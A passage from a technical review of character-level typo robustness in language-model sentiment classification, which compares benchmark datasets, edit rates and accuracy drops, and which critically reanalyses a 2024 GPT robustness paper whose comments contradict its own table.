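# Character-level text perturbations as a test of the robustness of large language models on sentiment classification

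## Sentiment benchmarks, prompts and character edits

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. It is part of sentiment analysis, which *TextBugger* (2018) describes as the use of language processing, statistics or machine learning to identify the sentiment in a text. Businesses use it to follow what people write online about their products. The older method was to train a separate program on thousands of labelled reviews. A large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives) can classify reviews without that step. The researcher gives it a question and the review, then reads its answer.

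People make typing errors, so a classifier that works only on clean text is of limited use. To test for this, researchers take labelled reviews, make character edits (deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping single letters), and compare the model's accuracy before and after. They call the model robust if its accuracy barely changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) uses the term for consistent performance where a change in the input should not change the output. Published results vary widely. A 2024 test of four of OpenAI's GPT language models reported falls of 17 to 26 percentage points, while other studies of misspelt reviews found much smaller ones. Comparing these results requires knowing what the reviews look like, where the edits come from and how each paper calculates its figure.

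### Three collections of reviews

The IMDB benchmark is a set of film reviews from the Internet Movie Database that Andrew Maas and colleagues at Stanford released in 2011. According to the original documentation, reproduced in *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, it has 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The labels come from the reviewers' own scores. Reviews with a score of 4 out of 10 or less are labelled negative, those with 7 or more are labelled positive, and the collectors left out those in between. No film has more than 30 reviews, and no film appears in both halves, so memorising titles does not help. A model that guesses, or that always answers "positive", scores 50%.

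Reported averages for the length of an IMDB review differ slightly. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give 215 words, and Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, give 234. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019), which excludes punctuation, gives just under 236 for the test reviews, which range from 7 to 2,379 words. An average of 215 to 235 is accurate enough for calculating edit rates. The typical review is shorter, because a few very long ones raise the average. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which still tests on IMDB and Yelp, gives a median of 161.

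The Yelp data are reviews of businesses in two easily confused versions. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built both from the 1.57 million reviews in Yelp's 2015 dataset challenge. In the five-class version, the model predicts the exact number of stars, and chance accuracy is 20%. In the two-class version, it predicts only whether the review is positive or negative, and chance accuracy is 50%. The 2015 paper mistakenly describes the positive class as 3 and 4 stars. Davidg707, in *Fix definition of positive/negative*, matched the two versions against each other and found that the negative class contains 1- and 2-star reviews, the positive class contains 4- and 5-star reviews, and 3-star reviews are left out. Reviews in the two-class version average 152 words, according to Jin and colleagues. The five-class reviews are almost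 the same length, since *FineText* (2019) reports 163 units of text per review in one version and 164 in the other.

The five-class version is much harder than the two-class version. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on both. Its error rate was about 2% with two classes and about 29% with five. This gap is unsurprising, since whether a reviewer gives 3 or 4 stars depends partly on temperament. When researchers write only "Yelp", the model's clean accuracy (the share of unaltered reviews it labels correctly) is often the best clue to which version they used.

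SST-2 consists of single sentences. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) parsed 10,662 excerpts of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes into 11,855 sentences. They broke these into 215,154 phrases and had three paid workers rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. For the two-class version, they dropped the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, which left 6,920 for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. The treebank also has a five-class version, which some robustness studies use. Zang and colleagues give an average of 17 words per sentence, and *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) gives 20.

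These labels record how readers judged the sentence, which can differ from what the reviewer thought of the film. In a supplement, Socher and colleagues quote an excerpt that Rotten Tomatoes had marked as favourable: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." The full review had given the film three stars out of five, which a reader would not guess from the sentence alone.

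Most training items in SST-2 are phrases rather than full sentences. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks, lists 67,000 training items for SST-2, several times the number of sentences in the whole treebank. The sample item on Hugging Face's page for the dataset is "hide new secretions from the parental units". The file sizes in Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* work out at about 70 bytes per training item and 122 per validation item, including index and label. A study that draws its test items from the training portion is therefore editing fragments roughly half as long as a sentence.

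| Dataset | Training / test items | Average words | Source of the label | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215–235 | reviewer's score out of ten | 50% |
| Yelp, two classes | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 | reviewer's stars | 50% |
| Yelp, five classes | 650,000 / 50,000 | about 152 | reviewer's stars | 20% |
| SST-2, whole sentences | 6,920 / 1,821 | 17–20 | readers' ratings | about 50% |

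The same edit rate affects long and short texts very differently. Misspelling one word in ten damages about 22 words in an average IMDB review, 15 in a Yelp review and two in an SST-2 sentence. The longer reviews still have many intact words, and Socher and colleagues remark that even classifiers that ignore word order do well on longer documents, because a few strong words such as "awesome" are enough. An SST-2 sentence may contain only one such word, so random damage that hits it would probably do more harm.

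### The prompt

A prompt is the whole text that the model receives. For sentiment classification, it consists of the review and an instruction that states the task.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Is this a positive or negative review? Answer with one word, "positive" or "negative". |
| Review | The story is stupid and obvious. |

Jin and colleagues print this question above their worked example, and the review is a test sentence from Socher and colleagues. Asking for a single word lets a program compare the answer with the stored label, which here is "negative".

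Older classifiers, such as the BERT models above, learn the task in training and receive only the review. A large language model also receives an instruction, whose wording can vary between studies. Two teams using the same reviews and model may therefore get different accuracies on unedited reviews. Researchers can also add typos to the instruction, which is a separate experiment because it corrupts the description of the task rather than the review.

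### Four character edits

Moradi and Samwald give a rule for each of the four basic edits. Their program picks a word at random and alters one letter or one pair of letters inside it. The rules can turn the word "stupid" in the review above into the following.

| Edit | Rule | Edited review |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | remove one letter, never the first or last | The story is stpid and obvious. |
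| Insertion | add a random letter, never at either end | The story is stuprid and obvious. |
| Replacement | exchange a letter for a neighbour on the keyboard | The story is stupud and obvious. |
| Swapping | exchange two adjacent letters | The story is stuipd and obvious. |

The restrictions make the edits milder. Deletion and insertion apply only to words of at least three letters, and a word that keeps its first and last letters is still fairly easy to recognise. Other researchers may allow edits at any position, or several in the same word, so "deletion" can do different amounts of damage in different papers. Edit rates can also be confusing, because they depend on whether words or characters are counted. Altering one letter in "The story is stupid and obvious." changes one of six words, about 17%, but only one of 32 characters, about 3%, counting spaces and the full stop.

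A person reads "stpid" as "stupid" with a letter missing. Most language models work on tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. The BERT tokenizer that Sun and colleagues used has a list of 30,000 pieces and marks a piece that continues a word with two hash signs. A common word such as "stupid" can be a single token, but "stpid" would not be on the list, so the tokenizer has to build it from smaller pieces, perhaps "st" and "##pid", though the exact split varies between tokenizers. Losing one letter can therefore replace a familiar token with two unfamiliar ones, and the model must work out their combined meaning from the context.

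Some papers report longer reviews because they count tokens instead of words. Sun and colleagues count word pieces and get average lengths of 292 for IMDB and 177 for two-class Yelp, while the averages in words are 215 to 235 for IMDB and 152 for Yelp. An edit rate computed on one count does not carry over to the other. Some models read single characters instead. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built one in 2015 and hoped that it would learn misspellings naturally.

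### Chance, search and real typing

The table above shows how each edit changes a word, but not how the tester chooses the word. For random edits, the tester picks words by chance, without looking at the model's answers. Most words in a long review, such as "the", "film" and "with", have little to do with the verdict, so most random edits miss the words that express it.

A searched edit, also called an adversarial edit, is one that the tester keeps because trials showed that it makes the model err. Jin and colleagues describe a typical search, though they substitute synonyms where others use misspellings. Their program first ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and recording how far the model's score for the correct label falls. It then tries replacements for each word, starting with the most important, and stops if one changes the model's answer. If none does, the program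 keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word. Against a BERT model trained on IMDB, this reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in a 215-word review. The search took an average of 1,134 queries per review.

People don't make 13 errors chosen in that way by accident, so Moradi and Samwald treat adversarial edits as worst cases that seldom occur in practice. Text length also has a different effect when the edits are adversarial. Zang and colleagues consider short SST-2 sentences harder to attack than IMDB reviews, presumably because a search has fewer words to try.

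People make typing errors in predictable ways. They hit a neighbouring key, or they spell a word as it sounds, such as "florescent" for "fluorescent". Researchers can imitate the first kind of error with a keyboard map, as in the replacement rule above, and the second with a list of misspellings. Moradi and Samwald use Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Such errors affect some letters and words more than others. A common misspelling probably also appears in the model's training text, whereas a random string like "stuprid" may never have occurred there.

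### Measuring the damage

Let *N* be the number of reviews, *A*₀ the clean accuracy and *A*₁ the accuracy on the edited reviews. Let *b* be the number of reviews that the model gets right before the edit and wrong after it, and *c* the number that go the other way. Then:

- accuracy drop = *A*₀ − *A*₁ = (*b* − *c*) / *N*, in percentage points
- relative drop = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀
- flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *N*

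Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. After the edits, it gets 12 of those 90 wrong but labels 4 of the 10 it had missed correctly, leaving 82 correct. The accuracy drop is 8 points, the relative drop is 8/90 or 8.9%, and the flip rate is 16%. The flip rate can never be lower than the accuracy drop, because it adds the 4 corrections to the 12 new errors, while the accuracy drop subtracts them.

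Papers do not always use these names or signs. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) subtract the clean score from the edited score, so their "robustness" is usually negative. How serious a relative drop is also depends on the chance level. A two-class model that falls from 90% to 50% has a relative drop of only 44%, but it now performs at chance. On five-class Yelp, a model that starts at 71% does not reach chance until it falls to 20%, a relative drop of 72%. With five classes, the flip rate also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because it counts only changes in correctness.

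### Why the label should survive

All these measures compare the model's answer on the edited review with the original review's label, which makes sense only if the label still fits the edited review. Moradi and Samwald base this assumption on earlier findings that people fully understand sentences with a few typos. If readers get the same meaning from "The story is stpid and obvious", the right answer is still "negative", and a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. Zhang, Pan and colleagues also choose edits that they consider consistent with the label.

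The assumption is reasonable for a few typos, but not for every edit. Zang and colleagues point out that even the smallest change of letters can alter the true label, for example when "she" becomes "he" in a test of gender identification. In a film review, hitting a neighbouring key can turn "full" into "dull". The effect of an edit also depends on what the label records. An IMDB or Yelp label is the reviewer's own rating, so typos don't make it wrong, though enough of them can prevent readers from working out what the reviewer thought. An SST-2 label is a reader's impression of the sentence, so an edit that changes how people read the sentence can make the stored label wrong.

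## Random letter deletion in four GPT models

The falls of 17 to 26 points come from a four-page conference paper, *Robustness of Large Language Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024). Tao, Shen and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and SST-2, both as written and with letters deleted at random. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo (a faster variant of GPT-4) and the older GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenAI has released several generations since, so the results describe the models of 2024.

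The edits are random, although the paper's title suggests they were found by a search. Tao and colleagues intend them to imitate ordinary users' mistakes and describe them as minor and realistic.

### The deletion procedure

The procedure has two parameters: the probability of deleting a character, *P*d, and the maximum number of deletions per sentence, *N*max. It works like this:

1. Split the sentence into its words, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ.
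2. For each character in each word, decide at random, with probability *P*d, whether to delete it.
3. Keep the total number of deletions in the sentence at or below *N*max.
4. Send the edited text to the model and compare its accuracy with that on the unedited text.

Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the *j*-th character of word *w*ᵢ, and let *I*(*c*ᵢⱼ) equal 1 if the program deletes that character and 0 if it doesn't. The limit in step 3 is then

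Σᵢ Σⱼ *I*(*c*ᵢⱼ) ≤ *N*max

where *i* runs over the words of the sentence and *j* over the characters of each word.

For the experiment, Tao and colleagues set the probability to 0.05 and the maximum to 10 per sentence. They also allowed only one altered character per word, a limit that is not in the formula. Unlike Moradi and Samwald's rules, the formula and settings don't protect any letters, so "no" can become "o" and "a" can disappear.

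It is not quite certain that the program only deletes letters. The description of the experiment mentions only deletion, but the caption of the paper's opening illustration refers to characters being deleted or replaced, and the settings refer to "alterations". The difference matters a little because a model may find a replaced letter harder or easier to handle than a missing one. The calculations below assume deletion.

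### Accuracy before and after

Each cell gives the accuracy on the unedited reviews, the accuracy on the edited reviews and, in brackets, the drop. The drops and means are calculated from the accuracies that Tao and colleagues report.

| Model | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.4% → 79.3% (17.1) | 94.7% → 73.2% (21.5) | 90.3% → 70.9% (19.4) | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | 94.7% → 71.3% (23.4) | 93.8% → 69.3% (24.5) | 88.7% → 68.7% (20.0) | 22.6 |
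| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% → 71.3% (22.8) | 93.8% → 68.3% (25.5) | 88.9% → 69.4% (19.5) | 22.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.3% → 69.5% (22.8) | 90.2% → 67.5% (22.7) | 86.9% → 62.2% (24.7) | 23.4 |
| Mean drop | 21.5 | 23.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

Accuracy fell in all twelve cases, by 17.1 to 25.5 percentage points. The relative drop ranged from 18% (GPT-4o on IMDB) to 28% (GPT-3.5-turbo on SST-2). Even with the smallest drop, GPT-4o went from misjudging about one IMDB review in 28 to about one in five. Accuracy after the deletions was still above the 50% expected from guessing in every case.

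Tao and colleagues do not say which version of the Yelp data they used. It was probably the two-class version, because accuracy on unperturbed text was 90% to 95%, while the BERT model that Sun and colleagues trained got only about 71% right with five classes.

### Comments that contradict the table

Some of the paper's comments on these results do not match its table. Tao and colleagues write that GPT-4o had the highest clean accuracy but the largest drop, while GPT-3.5-turbo fell relatively little, and they suggest a possible trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In the table, GPT-4o has the smallest drop on all three datasets, though on SST-2 its drop is only 0.1 points smaller than GPT-4-turbo's. GPT-3.5-turbo has the largest mean drop, at 23.4 points against 19.3 for GPT-4o. The model with the highest clean accuracy therefore lost the least, contrary to the suggested trade-off.

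GPT-4o also has the smallest relative drop on every dataset, so relative drops don't support the comment either. The comment comes closest to fitting the ratio of each model's error rate after deletion to its error rate before. GPT-4o's error rate on IMDB rose from 3.6% to 20.7%, nearly sixfold, while GPT-3.5-turbo's rose from 7.7% to 30.5%, about fourfold. But this ratio will be large for a model that starts with few errors after almost any damage, and Tao and colleagues describe drops in performance rather than ratios of error rates.

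The paper also calls SST-2 the most challenging dataset, with the highest drop for GPT-3.5-turbo. The models' accuracies on unedited text are lowest on SST-2, and three of the four models also have their lowest accuracy on edited text there. But SST-2 has the smallest mean drop, 20.9 points, compared with 21.5 for IMDB and 23.6 for Yelp. GPT-3.5-turbo had the largest drop on SST-2, 24.7 points, but GPT-4-turbo lost 25.5 on Yelp.

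Tao and colleagues' explanation is that SST-2 has fine-grained labels, which they think make the task more sensitive to edits. But SST-2 has only two labels. The five-class version is usually called SST-1, as in the survey *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020). The accuracies of 87% to 90% on unedited text also suggest a two-class task.

These contradictions could mean that the comments are careless, or that they describe earlier results and an error occurred when the table changed. The paper doesn't provide enough information to determine which. The rest of this section relies on the table because it is more specific than the comments.

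### How many words lost a letter

How surprising a drop of 20 points is depends on how much of each review the program damaged, which the settings do not make clear. The probability of 0.05 could apply to each character or to each word. The limit of 10 alterations per sentence could apply to each grammatical sentence or to the whole review. This second ambiguity does not affect SST-2, because every item is at most one sentence.

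The paper's wording suggests that 0.05 is the probability of altering each character. The formal description includes a random decision for every character, and the settings list 0.05 as the probability of character alterations. But that rate would damage about one word in five, which hardly fits the "minor" error that Tao and colleagues describe. A rate of 0.05 per word would damage one word in twenty, which fits that description better.

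Giving each word a 5% chance of losing a letter damages 5% of words on average. If the 5% chance applies to each character instead, longer words are more likely to be damaged. A word of *L* letters stays whole with probability 0.95<sup>*L*</sup>, so the chance of damage is 14% for "the", 26% for "stupid" and 46% for "unsatisfying". In *English Letter Frequency Counts*, Peter Norvig found an average length of 4.79 letters across 744 billion words in scanned books. Applied to his full distribution of word lengths, the formula gives an average chance of damage of 21% per word.

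Words in film reviews seem to be about as long as words in books. A 230-word review averaging 4.79 letters per word would have about 1,330 characters, including spaces. *A compression based framework for the detection of anomalies in heterogeneous data sources* (2019) gives averages of 1,395 characters for positive IMDB reviews and 1,295 for negative ones.

The calculations use 19 words for an SST-2 sentence and 230 for an IMDB review, in line with *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers. They use a range for Yelp because *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) reports an average of 136 words in the two-class test set, below the 152 given earlier. These lengths give the following expected numbers of damaged words.

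| Probability of 0.05 applies to | Limit of 10 applies to | SST-2 (19 words) | Yelp (136–152 words) | IMDB (230 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each word | each sentence | 1 | 7–8 | 11–12 |
| each word | the whole review | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| each character | each sentence | 4 | 29–32 | 48 |
| each character | the whole review | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The possible numbers of letters deleted from an IMDB review therefore differ by a factor of five. Dropping the limit of one letter per word, as in the printed formula, changes little. An SST-2 sentence would lose 4.6 letters on average instead of 4.0, and an IMDB review would lose 55 instead of 48.

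An invented sentence of 19 words shows what the two edit rates look like in practice.

| Edit rate | Typical result |
|---|---|
| None | The jokes are tired, the plot makes no sense, and the ending feels like an insult to the audience. |
| 0.05 per word | The jokes are tired, the plot makes no sense, and the endng feels like an insult to the audience. |
| 0.05 per character | The jokes are tird, the plot maes no sense, and the ending feels like an inslt to the audence. |

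Most people would read both edited versions without trouble and call them negative.

### Is a 20-point drop plausible at these rates?

When each word has a 0.05 probability of losing a letter, many SST-2 sentences remain unchanged. A 19-word sentence has about a 38% chance (0.95^19) of losing no letters, a 38% chance of losing exactly one, an 18% chance of losing two, and only about a 7% chance of losing more.

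In the 38% of cases without a deletion, the model receives the original text, so its accuracy should not change. The whole drop must come from the other 62%, where each sentence has lost one or two letters. For an overall drop of 20 points, accuracy on these altered sentences must fall by 20 / 0.62, or about 32 points.

GPT-3.5-turbo's overall drop of 24.7 points on SST-2 would require an even steeper drop on the altered sentences, about 40 points, from 86.9% to 47%, which is slightly worse than guessing. Real sentences also vary in length, and short ones are more likely to be left unaltered, so the true share of unaltered sentences would be somewhat above 38% and the required drops larger still.

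The result is even harder to explain if the test items were the shorter phrases in the training portion of SST-2. With a 0.05 chance of deletion per word, about 63% of nine-word phrases would stay unaltered. For overall accuracy to drop 20 points, accuracy on the altered phrases would have to fall by 54 points, to about 35% for GPT-4. Random guessing would score about 50%. Missing letters might make a model guess, but it is hard to see why they would make it choose the wrong label so often.

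Another test of the figures is how often a random deletion hits a word that matters. Suppose each sentence has a single opinion word of six letters, such as "stupid", and the model has to guess whenever this word loses a letter. GPT-4's accuracy on those sentences would fall from 88.7% to 50%. With a deletion probability of 0.05 per word, this would happen in 5% of sentences and lower overall accuracy by about 2 points. With a probability of 0.05 per character, it would happen in 26% of sentences and lower overall accuracy by about 10 points, compared with the reported drop of 20.

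This model is crude. The damage could be greater in sentences that depend on a longer word or on a "not", which can also lose a letter, and smaller in sentences with several opinion words. The model also overstates the damage by treating "stpid" as unintelligible to GPT-4. Still, it suggests that a deletion rate of 0.05 per word is far too low to explain the table, and that even 0.05 per character would have to do more harm than expected.

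The results for the long reviews are harder to explain. At a deletion rate of 0.05 per word, about 95% of the words in an IMDB review stay intact and the rest lose one letter each, yet GPT-4 lost 23.4 points. Jin and colleagues' search lowered their BERT model's score by 77 points with a similar number of changed words, but it chose the words by trial and replaced them entirely. Randomly deleting single letters would have had more than a quarter of that effect on a much stronger model.

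If the limit of 10 applies to the whole review and the probability to each character, about 21% of the words in an SST-2 sentence would lose a letter, against 7% in a Yelp review and 4% in an IMDB review. The mean drops are 20.9 points for SST-2, 23.6 for Yelp and 21.5 for IMDB, so they don't shrink as the reviews get longer, as those percentages would suggest. The position of the deletions might also matter. A program that works from left to right and stops after 10 deletions would make all of them in roughly the first 47 words of a review of about 230 words.

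The least implausible combination is a deletion rate of 0.05 per character with a limit per grammatical sentence. About one word in five would then lose a letter in all three datasets. Even so, the models should lose less accuracy on long reviews than on single sentences, because a long review expresses its sentiment in many ways.

The program may also have guaranteed at least one edit per text, as nlpaug, a Python library for making such edits, does by default. Tao and colleagues do not name their software, but their three settings resemble those of nlpaug. The library edits a set percentage of the words in a text, with a minimum of one word and a maximum of ten. At 5%, it would damage exactly one word in every 19-word sentence and exactly ten in every 230-word review. If the program worked this way, it would have edited every SST-2 sentence, and a single missing letter would have to account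 for an average drop of around 20 points.

### What the paper leaves out

Tao and colleagues do not report how many reviews they used, which part of each dataset the reviews came from, or how they worded the instruction. They do not explain how they turned the models' replies into labels, or how they handled replies that named neither label. They give no margins of error and do not mention repeating the random deletions. They also omit the exact model versions and the settings that control how much replies vary between runs. Above all, they do not make clear whether the program edited only the review or the instruction as well.

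The cause of a large drop could lie in one of these gaps, and editing the instruction is a strong candidate. In the paper's introduction, "prompt" means the instruction, and the review is a separate sample that may accompany it. Tao and colleagues then write that they alter characters "in the input prompts" and feed the "attacked prompt" to the model. Elsewhere they refer to errors in the input text, which could mean the review alone. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, by contrast, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) state that they left the instruction unedited in their experiments on arithmetic problems.

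The sample instruction in the previous section names each label twice. If each word has a 0.05 probability of losing a letter, the chance that at least one of these four label words is misspelled is 19%. If each character has a 0.05 probability of being deleted, the chance is 81%. A model that reads the options "positve" and "negative" may copy the misspelling into its answer, and a scoring program that accepts only exact matches would then count a correct classification as an error.

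Damage to the instruction could also explain why the drops are similar across datasets. IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 sentences, yet the mean drops differ by less than a point. If the instruction has the same length and the same chance of damage, that damage would do about the same harm whether a sentence or a long review followed it. The similarity is not proof, since other causes could produce it by coincidence.

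Edits to the instruction can cause drops of this size. *PromptRobust* (2023) altered only the instruction and left the SST-2 sentences unchanged. The average relative drop was 17% for ChatGPT and 24% for GPT-4, compared with 21% to 28% in Tao and colleagues' SST-2 results. The comparison is loose, because the edits in *PromptRobust* were found by search rather than made at random, and its averages include changes to whole words and sentences. Its results also varied widely, with standard deviations (29 and 38 percentage points) larger than the averages.

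The way the program scores replies could produce a large drop in accuracy even if the instruction stayed intact. All four models scored at least 87% on unedited reviews, so the scoring must have worked on normal replies. But a model that sees a garbled review might comment on the typos, offer a corrected version, or call the sentiment mixed. If the program counts all such replies as errors, the drop combines wrong judgements with missing ones. For GPT-4o on IMDB, unusable replies to about one in six of the reviews it got right before the deletions would account for the entire 17.1 points. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an earlier evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, lists the share of missing answers separately, so readers can check whether they explain a drop.

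The missing sample size matters less for the drops themselves, and the printed accuracies rule out some possible sizes. If each figure comes from a single run and is rounded correctly, none of the datasets can have had 100, 200 or 500 reviews, because each includes percentages that those totals cannot produce. The 872 validation sentences of SST-2 don't fit either, because GPT-4's clean accuracy is 88.7%, while 773 correct answers would give 88.6% and 774 would give 88.8%. A sample of 1,000 would fit every figure, and so would the full test sets.

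With 1,000 reviews, the 95% margin of error on a 20-point drop would be at least 2.5 points, and wider if the edits also corrected some wrong answers. Chance alone therefore could not explain twelve drops of this size. However, the order of GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4 on SST-2 could easily be due to chance, since their drops are 19.4, 19.5 and 20.0 points.

Repeating the random deletions would not change the score much if the program drew new ones for every review, because averaging over a thousand reviews already evens out lucky and unlucky deletions. But if the program edited the instruction once and used it for the whole dataset, a single unlucky deletion in a label word could lower the score on every review.

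The table is reasonable evidence that something in the edited condition cut accuracy by about a fifth to a quarter in most cases, but much weaker evidence that missing letters in the reviews were responsible. At the lower edit rate, each missing letter would have to reduce accuracy by an implausibly large amount. Other studies of misspelt reviews found smaller effects, and at least two other causes have not been ruled out.

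### Later citations and the prospects for a rerun

Tao and colleagues posted their paper on 22 December 2024 and have not revised or corrected it. No one appears to have published a replication. Zhuo and colleagues cite it together with *PromptRobust* as evidence that language models stay partly robust under such edits, while Tao and colleagues stress the models' vulnerability. Both descriptions fit the table, where accuracy falls by about 22 points on average but the models still label 62% to 79% of the edited reviews correctly.

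A rerun could settle most of the open questions cheaply if it edited the review and the instruction in separate conditions, fixed the number of deletions, and kept every reply. Repeating the test on the original models is harder. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for one version of GPT-3.5-turbo. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user points out that the 2026 shutdown list also includes "gpt-4-turbo" but omits the dated version that this alias refers to. Tao and colleagues give only general names like "gpt-4-turbo", so a later researcher could not be sure of testing the same models even where OpenAI still offers them.

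## Other tests with random or rule-based spelling errors on sentiment data

Until someone reruns the GPT test, the best check on its figures comes from studies in which a program misspells sentiment data without searching for a model's weak spots. Small classifiers built on models from 2018 and 2019 lost about as much accuracy as Tao and colleagues' GPT models, and in one study this happened after a single letter was changed. But large language models in two later studies lost almost no accuracy.

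### Small classifiers and a single wrong letter

Moradi and Samwald applied their editing rules to test four language models. Three split text into tokens: BERT, RoBERTa (the same design as BERT with more training) and XLNet (a relative of BERT that learns to predict words in varying orders). The fourth, ELMo, is an older model that builds each word from its characters. The researchers fine-tuned each model (continued its training on labelled examples of this one task) on film-review sentences from the treebank behind SST-2, with no added errors. They then altered the 2,210 test sentences, capping the edits per sentence at between one and four.

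With at most one edit allowed, the models' accuracy fell by the following amounts, in percentage points. I calculated the drops from the accuracies that Moradi and Samwald report.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Replacement | Swapping | Common misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.2% | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 30.2 |
| RoBERTa | 94.0% | 14.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 30.0 |
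| XLNet | 93.1% | 14.8 | 14.4 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 27.5 |
| ELMo | 87.6% | 7.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 23.5 |

A one-letter error in a sentence of 17 to 20 words affects 5% to 6% of the words. Such errors lowered the accuracy of the three token-based models by 14 to 19 points. ELMo was the least accurate of the four models on clean text but slightly more accurate than the others after a letter was inserted, deleted or replaced. Moradi and Samwald think its character-level input helped.

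Misspellings from Wikipedia's list hurt the models' performance far more than random letters did, even though the training data probably included those misspellings. The rule can alter only words on the list, which are mostly hard to spell and may carry more of a sentence's meaning than a word picked at random.

To check that the edited texts were still readable, Moradi and Samwald recruited 20 people and gave each 30 altered samples from their five datasets, with one to three edits per sample. The participants judged 94% of the samples to be understandable and to have kept their meaning. This gives some support to the assumption that the labels still apply after editing, but the participants saw the original text next to the altered one, so they already knew what it was supposed to say. The 94% also covers some changes to whole words, such as repeating a word, and Moradi and Samwald did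 not ask the participants to classify the sentiment.

The drops are about as hard to explain as the GPT models' drops, because a single randomly placed edit would usually miss the opinion word.

Adding more edits made surprisingly little difference. Averaged over all seven kinds of character edit in the study (the five above, doubling a letter, and changing capitals), the drops were:

| Maximum edits per sentence | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
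|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 21.7 | 17.5 |

The first edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 17.4 points, about 41% of its 42.2-point lead over the 50% expected from guessing. If each further edit had removed the same share of the remaining lead, four edits would have lowered accuracy by 37 points, but they lowered it by only 21.3. Perhaps some sentences are so close to the borderline that any edit changes how BERT classifies them, while the rest can withstand several errors. The clean and edited conditions may also have differed in something other than the letters, which lowered accuracy by the same amount however many letters changed.

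The study's changes to whole words partly test the second idea. Repeating a word lowered BERT's score by 4.6 points, and changing the tense of a verb lowered it by 2.1. If the editing software had damaged every text in some hidden way, these harmless changes should also have caused large drops, unless the fault affected only the character edits. Deleting an entire word lowered BERT's score by 18.5 points, slightly more than the 16.6 for deleting one letter. That comparison is rough because Moradi and Samwald used only 200 sentences for the word deletions, after checking by hand that a label still fitted.

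It is also unclear whether the models were sorting sentences into two classes or five. Moradi and Samwald describe the data as having five classes, and their 2,210 test sentences match the five-class version of the treebank, but a clean accuracy of 92% to 94% suggests two. With five classes, changing a single letter could more easily shift a prediction from "negative" to "very negative". The drops in accuracy would then be less surprising, but the clean accuracies would be hard to believe.

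### A library of text changes

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger collection of edits, made up of 117 short programs that researchers contributed in return for co-authorship. The programs range from one that adds keyboard typos ("butter fingers") to one that rewrites sentences in the manner of Yoda. To test the collection, the team altered a random fifth of the validation data for several tasks. For sentiment, they used two publicly available RoBERTa classifiers, one trained on SST-2 and one on IMDB. A fifth of SST-2's 872 validation sentences is about 174.

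The results for sentiment are averages over programs of the same type. For programs that work on characters, the average drop was 16.5 points on SST-2 and 26 on IMDB. Programs that swap or change words did less damage, with averages of 5.8 and 2.4 points. (The paper defines the measure loosely as a percentage, but one of its examples, a fall from 94% to 56%, matches an entry of 38, so these are percentage points.)

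The character figures are weaker evidence of large drops than they appear. Each is an average over only two programs, which Dhole and colleagues do not name in the table. Both programs altered every text they were given, but the table does not give the edit rate. A program that works on characters also need not imitate typing errors. The one in the example just mentioned replaces letters with similar-looking ones, such as "v" for "y", which few people do by accident. With 174 sentences, chance could also move a single program's result on SST-2 by five points or more.

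The higher figure for IMDB is still interesting, because spelling errors should affect the classification of long reviews less than that of single sentences. The drops that Tao and colleagues measured did not shrink with length either. We cannot tell whether the causes are related without knowing the two programs or their settings.

### Which edits a model notices

If a small classifier can fail on a text that people read easily, it would help to know which edits cause the trouble. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model suffers most from the kinds of edit that it is quickest to notice. They called this property learnability and measured it as follows:

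1. Give every training review a random label, 0 or 1, regardless of its sentiment.
2. Alter each review labelled 1 with probability *p*, and leave the reviews labelled 0 alone.
3. Train a model to predict the random labels. The edit is the only clue, so the model can succeed only by detecting it.
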